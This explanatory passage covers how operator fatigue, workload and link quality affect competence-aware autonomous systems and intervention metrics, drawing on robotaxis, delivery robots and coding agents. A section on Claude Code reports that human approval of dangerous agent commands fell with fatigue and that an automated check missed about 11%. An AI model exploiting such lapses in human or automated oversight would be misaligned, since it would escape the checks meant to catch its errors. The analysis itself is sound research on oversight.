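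In a navigation test with four simulated robots, bidding earned an average reward of −132, compared with −200 for an earlier method that assumes the human's failure rates are known. The test favoured bidding because those rates were unknown and varied at random. The simulated human's ability also stayed constant during each run. With a real operator, requests made to gather information would add to the workload and could cause the fatigue they were meant to detect.

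When a robotaxi draws on a large pool of agents, each answer may come from a different person, so its own requests would provide almost no information about any one of them. The company would need to keep a central estimate of each agent's condition and update it with results from the whole fleet.

### Deferral to an expert who tires

Research on "learning to defer" deals with a similar choice, whether software should classify a case itself or pass it to a human expert. Most of these methods treat the expert's accuracy as constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes accuracy depend on the number of cases the expert has already handled in the session. With one of its example settings and a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 cases, falls to 85% after 75, and levels off near 70%.

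The software receives each image and the number of cases it has already passed to the expert. It learns to maximise the accuracy of the final decisions while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. Because each deferral makes later ones less reliable, the software may do better to handle a moderately hard image itself and save the expert for later.

Zhang and colleagues tested this way of modelling fatigue on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue. Averaged over different divisions of work, accuracy was about one to three percentage points higher than with the best competing method. On one data set, the lead grew with fatigue, as expected, from 0.8 points when experts barely tired to 5 points when they tired quickly. Every method was trained for the fatigue pattern it was tested on.

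The experts were simulated, even in the part of the paper headed "Real-world Human Studies". For that test, Zhang and colleagues took a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists, who recognised 78% of cases at first and 66% after 100 readings. They applied the curve to the answers of simulated experts looking at colon slides.

The method again counts tasks, but it models a gradual decline in performance instead of Feng's sudden drop. Training on many different fatigue curves makes it less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't use an expert's mistakes to update its estimate of that expert. In the test, easy and hard images add equally to fatigue, and a simulated expert is equally likely to get either wrong, so the method doesn't have to separate the effects of fatigue from those of difficulty.

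Other work on deferral is also moving away from treating experts as fixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes changing the deferral rule when conditions shift and the software's uncertainty rises. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists adaptation to changing experts as ongoing work. Zhang and colleagues plan to make each case's effect on fatigue depend on its difficulty, add sensor measurements and run trials in real workplaces.

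## Operators whose condition is observed

A company's software can log who is on duty, who is busy with another vehicle and how good each connection is, so these facts don't have to be inferred from operators' mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues built a planner, called a contextual competence-aware system, that uses such information. It keeps the fixed-operator model's levels of autonomy and still learns from feedback, but it adds the operators' condition to the state. Competence then depends on the task, who is supervising and what condition they are in.

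### The operator model

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual states, θ₁ to θ_N | The condition of each of the N operators | Tired, busy or on an unstable link |
| Shared context, θ_C | Facts that affect everyone | Demand from the rest of the fleet, weather |
| State transitions, T_H | The chance that these conditions change at each step | A free operator becomes busy |
| Feedback profile, λ | The chance of each response, given the operator's state | A tired operator approves without looking |
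| Human cost, ρ | The burden of helping, given the operator's state | Other vehicles wait longer |
| Result of human control, τ_H | The chance of each outcome when the operator takes over | A takeover on a poor link fails |

The definition of competence stays the same, except that the state now includes the operators' condition and the planner maximises expected reward instead of minimising cost. The same car's competence at the same crossing might be level 1 (approval) when an alert operator is free and level 3 (no human involvement) when all operators are busy.

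The state transitions can depend on what the machine does. For example, a car that enters a hazardous area might trigger an alert that interrupts an operator. The planner can therefore try to reach a difficult place when the right person is likely to be free. Takeovers can also fail in this model, unlike in the original simulations.

Mahmud and colleagues left the rules on permission unchanged. The machine still needs a human's permission to try a new level, but the record of permitted levels doesn't depend on who gave permission or what condition they were in. Permission from a tired operator would therefore still apply when someone else is supervising. Mahmud and colleagues mention that these limits could also depend on context, but don't develop the idea.

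### An expert and an apprentice

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate the model with a robot that can go to a destination worth 100 points or one worth 10. The route to the better destination crosses ice beside water. The robot and an apprentice operator would probably slide into the water, but an expert can cross safely. Each trip is equally likely to begin with an expert or an apprentice on duty.

The contextual planner pursues the 100 points when the expert is on duty and takes 10 otherwise, for an average of 55 before any penalty for help. The fixed-operator planner doesn't distinguish between the two operators. It uses a single estimate that ice crossings succeed about half the time, so it always takes the safe route and earns 10.

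Choosing the safe 10 points makes sense only if falling in loses more than 80 points, because a 50% chance of 100 points is otherwise worth 50. The example prohibits entering the water but gives no figure for the loss.

Costen and colleagues' planner would also reach the better destination with the expert, but it would use more of the expert's time. It switches between routes planned separately for the robot and the human. The robot's own route leads to the 10-point destination, so the expert has to take control early. The contextual planner works out the route and the handover together, so it can find a route that needs less help.

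### Simulated drone photos

In the first simulation, a drone photographs four waypoints, and an operator who also assists other drones checks the photos. An available operator can take photos or check them. A partially available operator can check them at the usual cost, but taking them costs more. A busy operator can do neither. At every waypoint, the operator is at least as good a photographer as the drone.

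| Planner | Task reward | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human does everything | 262.52 | 240.81 | 21.70 |
| Random choice of who acts | 210.95 | 162.2 | 48.82 |
| Costen's, with operator states known | 285.81 | 178.4 | 107.40 |
| Fixed operator | 260.01 | 143.7 | 116.00 |
| Costen's, with states known and human cost counted | 227.80 | 52.35 | 174.90 |
| Contextual | 212.58 | 24.35 | 188.23 |

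The contextual planner had the best total but nearly the lowest task reward. It earned 47 fewer points of task reward than the fixed-operator planner but incurred 119 fewer points of human cost. Its advantage therefore depends on how much an operator's time is worth. If each point of human cost counted for less than about 0.4 points of task reward, the fixed-operator planner's behaviour in the table would score higher, although the contextual planner would have asked for more help under that weighting.

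Most of the contextual planner's lead comes from using the operator's state and penalizing help. Costen's planner does nearly as well when it includes both, and planning across several levels of autonomy adds only the remaining 13 points.

All the planners in the table started with a model of how the operator would respond. In a separate test, where they had to learn this model, the contextual planner eventually chose the best level of autonomy in 100% of cases and the fixed-operator planner in 78%. The fixed-operator planner's reward stopped improving after about 500 missions.

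### Delivery routes and unstable links

The second simulation has a delivery vehicle and two remote operators. The local operator always has a stable link but may be busy with another vehicle. The global operator is always free, but their link has a 25% chance of switching between stable and unstable at each step. On a stable link, the global operator can drive the vehicle in easier conditions and answers approval requests with a consistency of 0.8. On an unstable link, they can only answer approval requests, with a consistency of 0.7. Mahmud and colleagues chose these values and did not derive them from measured delays.

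At each step, the local operator becomes busy with probability 1 − 0.5^d and available with probability 0.5^d, where d is demand from the fleet. The paper explains that the operator is always available when there is no demand. It is easy to misread d as a multiplier, which makes the two probabilities appear to be swapped, because the operator would then always be busy when there was no demand.

The contextual planner had the lowest average cost on all eight routes. Its cost was between 1% (68.44 against 69.40) and 19% (142.85 against 176.00) lower than the fixed-operator planner's. Summed over the routes, cost was 13% higher with the fixed-operator planner and 8% higher with the version of Costen's planner that counts human cost.

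Both competence-aware planners then learned during 200 deliveries. When the weather and time of day stayed the same, both eventually chose the best level for every action, though the fixed-operator planner took much longer. When conditions varied, the fixed-operator planner's share of correct choices kept fluctuating and fell as low as 70%, while the contextual planner still reached 100%. The fixed-operator planner also requested help about twice as often.

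### Why the average doesn't improve with data

Suppose a car loses an average of 5 points when it crosses a junction alone. Asking an alert operator loses 2 points, but asking a tired one loses 12 because of delays and wrong answers. If the operator is alert half the time, asking loses 7 points on average. A planner that uses only this average always crosses alone and loses 5. A planner that receives the operator's condition as an input asks when the operator is alert and crosses alone otherwise, for an average loss of 3.5.

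More data would make the estimate of 7 more precise but would not separate it into 2 and 12. The average also changes with the roster. If the operator is alert 80% of the time, asking loses only 4 points on average, so the fixed-operator planner should always ask. Its best choice has reversed, even though the car and the operator's performance in each condition are the same as before. Changes in weather and time of day can have the same effect, which would explain the fluctuations in the delivery simulation.

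In many situations, the same level of autonomy is best whatever the operator's condition. The fixed-operator planner can choose correctly in all of these, so it can reach 78% without any information about the operator's condition.

Adding the operator's condition also makes the convergence theorem's independence assumption more realistic. If the model includes tiredness, the responses within each condition may be close to independent, as the proof requires. If the model leaves out an important condition, such as a distracting colleague, the responses are again dependent.

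### Too little data on the worst conditions

The theorem still requires the machine to keep encountering every combination of state and action, and the state now includes the operators' condition. Ten operators, each rested or tired and on a good or bad link, have more than a million possible joint conditions. The feedback profile needs only the condition of the operator who is currently helping, so the number falls to 40, but the machine has to learn those 40 for every kind of situation.

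The most worrying combinations of conditions are often the rarest. If operators are tired for 10% of requests and have a bad link for 5%, and the two are unrelated, only about 50 of every 10,000 answers come from a tired operator on a bad link. If each of these answers has a 4% chance of being wrong, there is a 13% chance that all 50 are right. A company that relied on the raw counts would then estimate an error rate of zero for its worst condition.

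More operating time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a few early errors make the machine avoid tired operators on bad links, it stops collecting data about them and may never correct an estimate that was too low.

When a combination of fatigue and link quality is rare, the usual approach is to estimate the two effects separately and then combine them. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* likewise stresses that a robot has to generalise from earlier experience when it visits some states very rarely. But combining the effects requires a rule, and SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA use different ones. Only data from the rare combination can show which rule is more accurate.

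### Readings that are often wrong

Mahmud and colleagues assume that the planner always knows the operator's true state, and argue that a company can reasonably obtain this information. That is plausible for the states they simulated, which were whether an operator is free and whether a link is stable. They mention fatigue as another possible state but did not simulate it, and no log records fatigue directly.

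An inaccurate reading can be worse than none. In the junction example, suppose a sensor correctly identifies the operator as alert or tired 67% of the time. When it indicates "alert", asking the operator loses an average of 0.67 × 2 + 0.33 × 12, or about 5.3 points, compared with 5 for crossing alone. A planner that treats every reading as true would lose about 5.15 points on average, slightly more than the 5 it would lose by ignoring the sensor. The sensor becomes useful only above 70% accuracy.

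In *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (2024), Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues had 26 people play a ten-minute game in which they put out fires with a remotely controlled robot while maintaining its water supply. Software used heart signals, eye movements and actions in the game to classify the team as performing well or badly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for each class) of about 67%. A controller then decided whether the human should steer the robot or let it drive itself.

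The researchers developed one controller that treated the classifications as true and another that kept a probability for each state, as Costen's planner does. To their surprise, the first controller always left the human in charge. Teams put out an average of 22.7 fires with the first controller and 23.4 with the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lowest score was 6 with the first and 14 with the second. This suggests that allowing for uncertainty protects those who cope worst, but each minimum comes from a single mission.

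A robot that always drove itself did better than either, averaging 25.6 fires, and people rated that arrangement the least demanding. Angelotti and colleagues excluded it from their comparison because they consider it inadvisable in critical missions, where an operator has to stay alert. Even so, a company should check whether giving operators an easier job would work better than adapting to their condition.

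The heart measurements were a particular weakness. The software compared each person's heart-rate variability with a resting measurement taken before the mission, but the same person's resting measurements varied by up to eightfold. A bad baseline biases every comparison made with it, so collecting more readings during the mission can't correct the error.

### Tests with human operators

None of Mahmud and colleagues' results involved real people. Later experiments have tested parts of the idea.

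Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, studied differences in operators' ability. Twenty people worked in pairs to help a nursing robot, one in the room and the other at a remote screen, while both solved Sudoku puzzles. By the end of 20 minutes of practice, software had estimated each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness. It then assigned each of the robot's problems based on these estimates, the problem's urgency and each person's workload.

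The pairs solved 85% of problems within the time limit, compared with 69% when the software assigned them at random, and solved Sudokus just as fast. Random assignment is a weak comparison because it doesn't even account for the fact that only the person in the room can move an object too large for the robot's gripper. The method also doesn't represent fatigue.

Task load is easier to observe than fatigue because software can count the tasks it assigns. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, had people classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. In one experiment, they estimated how participants' error rates changed with the number of objects. The software used these rates to calculate how much referring each object to the operator would reduce the loss. For every possible load,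 it selected the objects with the largest reductions, then chose the load with the lowest total loss.

Their simulation assigns a penalty of 8 to a false alarm, 12 to a missed hostile object and 0.5 to each referral. If the software estimates a 40% chance that an object is hostile, the expected penalty is 4.8 when it decides without the operator. Referring the object to a lightly loaded operator who errs 5% of the time lowers the expected penalty to about 1, a reduction of 3.8. If a heavy load raises the operator's error rate to 30%, the reduction falls to 1.4, and referral may no longer be worthwhile for an object the software can classify with more certainty.

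In a second experiment with people, this method did significantly better than one that chose referrals without taking the individual objects into account. Both methods used the measured effect of task load, so the difference shows the value of choosing the right objects and doesn't measure how much modelling the operator's load helped.

A log of recent answers can also serve as an observed state. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trained software to decide whether to label an image itself or pass it to a person, based partly on that person's recent record. They tested it by replaying 200 real answers from each of three people. It was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than software that ignored changes over time, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The accuracy curves used in training appear to come from the same answers,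 so the test doesn't show that the software could predict how a person would perform in their next session.

The recent record contributed little to these gains. In simulation, withholding it reduced them by at most 0.36 points, because position in the session already predicted most of the change. The record helped more when the simulated person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Mou and colleagues also suggest occasionally passing a case to a person just to check whether that person has recovered.

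Other extensions still use simulated people. Zhang and colleagues reset their count of cases for each session, so several nights of short sleep in a row have no effect. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) simulates up to six operators who tire and recover while supporting 16 robots, with limited communication and messages that can expire. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 thesis that includes the contextual model, shows how to extend the fixed-operator model to states that the machine can't fully observe, a step that Mahmud and colleagues leave to future work for the contextual model.

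### Monitoring and gaming

A planner that depends on an operator's condition gives the company a reason to monitor its staff and gives staff a reason to influence the readings. An operator who wants fewer requests can claim to be overloaded, while one who fears losing shifts can hide fatigue. These distortions go in opposite directions, so the company can't correct for them with a fixed adjustment.

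Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* that people may lie about their workload. In their experiment, 16 pairs looked for abnormal objects in live video from robots. A controller moved camera views between partners based on self-reports, on readings from a wristband, headset and webcam, or on both. To guard against false answers and faulty sensors, the combined version weighted self-reports and sensor readings equally. This halves the influence of a false report, but also that of an honest report of fatigue that the sensors missed.

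Average scores were 403.9 with sensors alone, 402.1 with both sources, 376.4 with self-reports alone and 372.3 with a fixed, equal division. The overall difference was significant only at the 10% level, which Jo and colleagues chose because the study was exploratory. The participants were volunteers with no job at stake, so the low score with self-reports can't show how much real employees would fake their reports.

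Sensor readings are harder to fake than questionnaire answers but reveal more about the person. Mou and colleagues warn that a company could reuse even a log of right and wrong answers to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using it only to decide who handles each case. That restriction would be hard to keep in remote assistance, where the same records could help investigators explain a crash or managers decide whom to retrain. Mou and colleagues add that when software rates a person as unreliable and takes over more of the work, human oversight shrinks just as the software's own errors matter more. They want experts to remain able to override the software.

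A company can avoid much of this intrusion by using data it already needs to run the service, such as time since login, requests handled, queue length and link delay. These measure workload and connection quality well but indicate fatigue only roughly, because they don't include sleep.

Operators can also help decide how to divide the work. Jo and colleagues tested an arrangement in which each pair agreed beforehand how to divide the cameras and kept to that division. These pairs scored only about 2% less than those whose cameras the controller reassigned using sensors alone. Sixteen pairs are too few to establish which arrangement is better, but the agreed division required no headset, wristband or webcam.

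## Intervention counts as evidence of competence

A planner can take account of its operator's condition at every step, but regulators and customers usually see only the intervention rate, which is the number of times a human stepped in divided by an amount of work, such as kilometres, trips or hours. Some companies instead report the share of distance or time that the machine covered alone. The intervention rate depends on the machine, but also on how many of its mistakes operators noticed and how often they stepped in unnecessarily. A low rate is therefore not enough to show that a machine is capable, though it is natural to read it that way.

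### Needed, missed and unnecessary interventions

An intervention is needed if the machine would otherwise have failed, for example by hitting something or getting stuck. The count is then

observed interventions = N × p + U,

where N is the number of needed interventions, p is the probability that the operator acts when one is needed, and U is the number of unnecessary interventions. The operator misses N × (1 − p) cases, and these don't appear in the count. In the competence-aware models, p and U would both follow from the feedback profile.

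The table applies the formula to 1,000 km of driving by the same machine with two operators.

| Per 1,000 km | Alert operator | Tired operator |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions needed (N) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the operator acts (p) | 95% | 60% |
| Needed interventions made | 9.5 | 6 |
| Unnecessary interventions (U) | 3 | 1 |
| Observed count | 12.5 | 7 |
| Missed cases | 0.5 | 4 |

The tired operator makes 44% fewer interventions and misses eight times as many cases, although the machine hasn't changed. A company that moved its testing from day shifts to night shifts could report this drop as progress. The count could fall even if the machine got worse. If a new software version needed 15 interventions, the tired operator would intervene 15 × 0.6 + 1 = 10 times, still fewer than 12.5, and would miss six cases.

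A count of 7 would also fit an alert operator and a much better machine that needs only about 4.2 interventions per 1,000 km. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to find p and U separately and then calculate N = (observed − U) / p.

### When the machine starts the request

The formula describes an operator who watches and decides when to act. If the machine requests help instead, the intervention count depends mainly on how uncertain the software must be before it sends a request.

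In 1,000 km, a robotaxi might meet 10 situations that it can't handle alone and 1,000 slightly odd ones that it can. With a cautious threshold, it requests help in 9.5 of the hard situations and 5% of the odd ones, for a total of 59.5 requests. With a less cautious threshold, it requests help in 6 of the hard situations and 0.5% of the odd ones, for a total of 11. The second threshold cuts requests by 82%, but it raises the number of hard situations the car enters without help from 0.5 to 4.

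The operator's alertness hardly affects this count. The cautious car sends 59.5 requests whether its agents answer 99% or 60% of them correctly, so only an audit of the answers can reveal a tired agent.

If a company counts answers instead of requests, the apparent amount of human help also depends on how fast agents respond, because the software keeps working on its questions while it waits. If it resolves 80% of them within 10 seconds and 90% within 20, agents who take 10 seconds will answer 20% of the requests, and agents who take 20 seconds will answer only 10%. A long queue would also lower the share that agents answer.

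### The 2026 dispute over disclosure

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how often remote sessions take place and what proportion of them lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. None gave either figure. His office calls the frequency "critical" for judging safety risks and accuses the companies of hiding their vehicles' "true level of autonomy". It argues that cars that often need guidance still rely heavily on people, even if nobody steers them remotely. The office finds Tesla's silence especially concerning because Tesla's operators can drive the cars and the company sells a system called "Full Self-Driving" that requires constant human supervision.

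May Mobility said it withheld its rate because the rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and because figures without a standard definition could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information, and Tesla cited trade secrets. For Aurora, Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies and that the company is confident in its procedures. Motional and Zoox gave no frequency and no specific reason for omitting it.

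Waymo made the fullest argument, writing in its letter that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of" its automated driving system. According to the letter, the software sends requests even when it can confidently proceed, and resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. Waymo adds that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, but it gives no figures.

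The threshold example supports Waymo's argument about the raw count, since the same car could send 59.5 requests or 11. But the argument doesn't apply to Markey's second figure, which would exclude every request that the software resolved by itself. Waymo's claim that the data is irrelevant also conflicts with its reasons for keeping it secret, because data that revealed so much to competitors would also be informative to a regulator. The same letter describes the data as "trade secrets related to the performance of our ADS" and warns that competitors would gain deep insights into Waymo's engineering progress.

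The public can't assess these services without such data, as Markey's office says, but the office is wrong to suggest that the frequency of requests alone would show how autonomous a car is. A more useful disclosure would give the number of requests per 1,000 km, the share that agents answered before the software resolved them, the share of answers that changed the car's plan, and the error rate found in audits.

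For now, outsiders can calculate only a loose upper limit on how often agents answer. Waymo's pool of about 70 agents provides 11,760 hours of work a week, and the company reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend at most about 106 seconds on each trip, enough for three or four 30-second answers. The true figure could be far lower, such as one answer in 50 trips.

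Motional reported that the share of its remote interactions concerning unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now. It credits better lane changes and avoidance, which is plausible, but a falling share doesn't show that obstacle interactions became less frequent. If 100 interactions once included 90 about obstacles and 10 about other matters, the share could have fallen to 6% because obstacle interactions dropped to fewer than one while the others stayed at 10, or because obstacle interactions stayed at 90 while the others rose to 1,410.

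### California's disengagement reports

California has the longest public record of intervention counts. From 2014, its rules required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report "disengagements" to the Department of Motor Vehicles every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode after a technology failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take over.

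Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reported 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles in its first report and 124 over 635,868 miles in its second, a drop from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, 272 of the first 341 involved technology failures, such as broken wires or abnormal sensor readings, and drivers took over for safety reasons in the other 69. An alert driver matters most in those 69 cases. The lower rate may well reflect better cars, but easier roads or less cautious drivers would also have reduced it.

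The California DMV eventually dropped the measure. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to include precautionary and routine takeovers, which belong to U in the formula. The written definition was narrower than this explanation suggests, covering only failures and takeovers that safety required. Companies therefore had to judge which takeovers were necessary, and two companies could classify the same event differently.

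The reports also left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) states that the reports are not designed for comparing companies and that they exclude private roads, other states and simulation. A company could therefore have done its riskiest testing elsewhere. The reports also excluded vehicles operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. Cars drove nearly half of the 9 million test miles with no driver inside to take over, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

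Companies no longer have to file these reports. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. Companies must now report crashes and total mileage under both testing and deployment permits, along with three kinds of event:

- Hard braking, during testing only. The car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.
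- System failures after which a test driver takes over.
- Immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away.

Sensors can record hard braking whether or not anyone notices the danger, so the hard-braking measure avoids the problem of the tired operator. The system-failure measure doesn't, because a driver who fails to take over still lowers the count. The definition of immobilisation is narrow and would cover at most about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco power cut, because the cars drove on by themselves after the rest. None of the new measures counts help requests, so the rules don't provide the figures Markey wanted.

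### Estimating p and U

Evaluators can start by separating the results by hours on shift, workload and link quality. Suppose alert operators intervene 12.5 times per 1,000 km and tired ones 7 times. If alert operators cover 80% of the kilometres, the combined rate is 11.4 interventions per 1,000 km. If they cover only 50%, it falls to 9.75, a 14% drop caused entirely by the change in roster. Evaluators can remove this effect by applying the same mix of conditions to both periods. The adjustment doesn't explain why tired operators intervened less, since the roads may have been easier at night.

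Test cases measure p directly. A company can slip recorded scenes with established answers into its agents' queue, or show recorded hazards to people who watch several machines. If operators catch 60 of 100, p is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The cases have to look like ordinary work, because an operator who recognises a test will try harder. They also have to be rare, because frequent tests may keep operators more alert than their real job does, which would make p look too high.

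Replay helps to estimate U. Engineers run the software in simulation from the moment of an intervention and see whether it would have failed. The main weakness is that the simulation relies on guesses about how other road users would react. May Mobility already turns interactions that its agents handled poorly into simulations for training, so it has some of the tools needed for this. But replaying only the interventions can't reveal missed cases, because nobody intervened in those.

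Finding missed cases requires reviewers to look at driving that seemed uneventful. They should not know whether the operator acted, how the scene ended, or how long the operator had been on shift, because people who know that a crash followed tend to judge the earlier decision harshly. At four missed cases per 1,000 km, reviewers sampling at random would watch 250 km of driving for each one they found. They can save time by choosing more clips with hard braking or high software uncertainty and weighting the results to correct for that choice. Tesla and Waymo both audit samples of their operators' work, but neither company told Markey whether its reviewers work blind.

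Even a corrected estimate needs a margin of error. Seven interventions in 1,000 km are compatible with a long-run rate of about 3 to 14 per 1,000 km, so a test of that length couldn't reliably distinguish the tired operator's count from the alert operator's. Over 10,000 km, the same rate would give 70 interventions. If replay showed that 10 were unnecessary and p was 60%, the estimate of N would be 60 / 0.6 = 100. After allowing for chance in both the count and the 100 test cases, the plausible range is still about 70 to 140.

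### Delivery robots in Seoul

Baemin, a South Korean food delivery platform, runs more than 20 pavement robots in Seoul's Gangnam District. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) gives the 99.2% as a share of journeys in its headline but as a share of distance in the article. The figure comes from an announcement by Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, on 2 December 2026, not from a published study. *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) also attributes it to the company.

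The share of distance robots drive without human control can differ greatly from the share of journeys they complete without help. On a 2 km trip, 0.8% of the distance is 16 metres. If operators took over for 16 metres on every trip, no robot would finish a delivery alone. If they took over for 160 metres on one trip in ten, 90% of deliveries would need no help. In both cases, robots would drive 99.2% of the distance themselves. A robot that waits ten minutes at a crossing for an answer also adds nothing to the distance under human control.

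Woowa Brothers reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level, and that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. But operators used to watch every robot continuously, and now the system assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. An operator who isn't watching makes few unnecessary interventions, but also can't catch a mistake that the robot doesn't detect. Some of the fall could therefore come from the new arrangement rather than from better robots, and the announcement doesn't separate the two effects.

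Other figures suggest that the service improved. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to customer pickup fell by 17%. Robots that often got stuck would be unlikely to achieve that. To assess safety, an evaluator would need the number of collisions and near misses, including those that no operator saw.

### A robot arm and three ways to share control

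In the robot-arm experiment that measured workload, Zhou and colleagues also recorded how often people intervened and how often the task succeeded. The same people used the same robot software with three rules for combining their commands with the robot's. Under "takeover", any human command replaced the robot's. "Blending" averaged the two with equal weight. The "cosine" rule gave the robot more weight when its intended direction agreed with the person's.

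| Control | Human input, simulation | Success, simulation | Human input, real arm | Success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 0% | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Cosine | 42.9% | 75.0% | 43.0% | 67.2% |
| Blending | 46.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% | 64.3% |
| Takeover | 32.2% | 65.5% | 44.3% | 77.4% |
| Human alone | 100% | 44.0% | 100% | 34.5% |

Human input is the share of time the person spent giving commands. In simulation, the cosine and blending rules required almost the same share, but one succeeded 75% of the time and the other 44%. Takeover required about ten percentage points less input than the cosine rule and succeeded less often. On the real arm, all three rules required about the same input. Their success rates differed by up to 13 points, but with only about 80 attempts per rule, chance could explain the gap.

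More human control didn't reliably improve success. On the real arm, success was lowest with no human input and highest with human input about 44% of the time. When the person did everything, success was less than half as high as that peak. Ranking these systems by how little the human intervened would put the robot working alone first, even though it failed more than nine times in ten.

The operator's skill probably matters too. In separate simulated tasks, experienced users succeeded 92.6% to 97.4% of the time while giving input on only 10.8% to 30.0% of steps. Because the tasks differed, it is unclear how much of the gap came from experience. Zhou and colleagues list the operator's timing and skill among the limits on performance.

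### Approvals for AI coding agents

Coding agents provide better evidence on p than anything the vehicle companies have published. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs code on a user's computer, and long required users to approve each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The high approval rate for permission prompts could mean that nearly all the commands were safe, or that users had stopped reading them.

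Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on.

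The fall from 17% to 5% resembles the example of the tired operator, since the commands were no less dangerous late in a session. Part of the fall could reflect which testers were still working, because those who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The overall figure also calls for some caution, because testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and because Anthropic was justifying a product change that replaces most human approvals with the automated check. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real", but points out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

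These figures also show why p is not enough without U. If every refusal by ordinary users were necessary, a 3% refusal rate and a p of 13.6% would mean that 22% of all commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe. Most refusals probably have other causes, such as a user wanting the agent to try a different approach.

Anthropic's results can also be used to test a method for estimating missed cases when the true total is unknown. Two reviewers examine the same events, and the overlap between their catches gives an estimate of how many both missed. The testers caught 143 commands, the automated check caught 937, and both caught 137. If the two were independent, the total would be 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. The true total was 1,053, so the estimate is 7% too low. It is low because the two were not independent. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only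 5% of those it missed. A robotaxi company could use the same method on its agents' answers, but should expect it to underestimate the errors for the same reason.

An intervention count can also rise because people change how they supervise, even as their trust in the system grows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

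Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less attentive supervision could explain the drop in interventions but not easily the rise in success, so the two together are much better evidence that the agent improved than the drop alone.

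## Hours, staffing and delay as conditions of a competence claim

An operator error rate measured on day shifts with a good connection supports a claim about those conditions, but it doesn't show how the service performs at 4 a.m. or during a power cut. A conditional claim states the limits within which it applies. For example, a company might claim that its service is acceptably safe as long as operators work no more than nine hours, stay below 70% utilisation and have no more than 250 milliseconds of latency each way.

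Companies already limit their claims to particular roads and weather. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated system should be able to work. Tests with rested operators can't prove that tired operators are competent, just as tests in Arizona sunshine can't prove that a car can drive in snow. California's legal definition of the domain lists the environment, time of day, traffic and road features. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention the operator.

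### Average, near-worst and worst conditions

Suppose a company promises that no more than 10 help requests in 1,000 will get a wrong or late answer. Its audits divide the year's hours into three groups.

| Hours | Share of hours | Failures per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 |
| Strained, such as the end of a busy night shift | 9% | 20 |
| Severe, such as a surge of requests over poor links | 1% | 200 |

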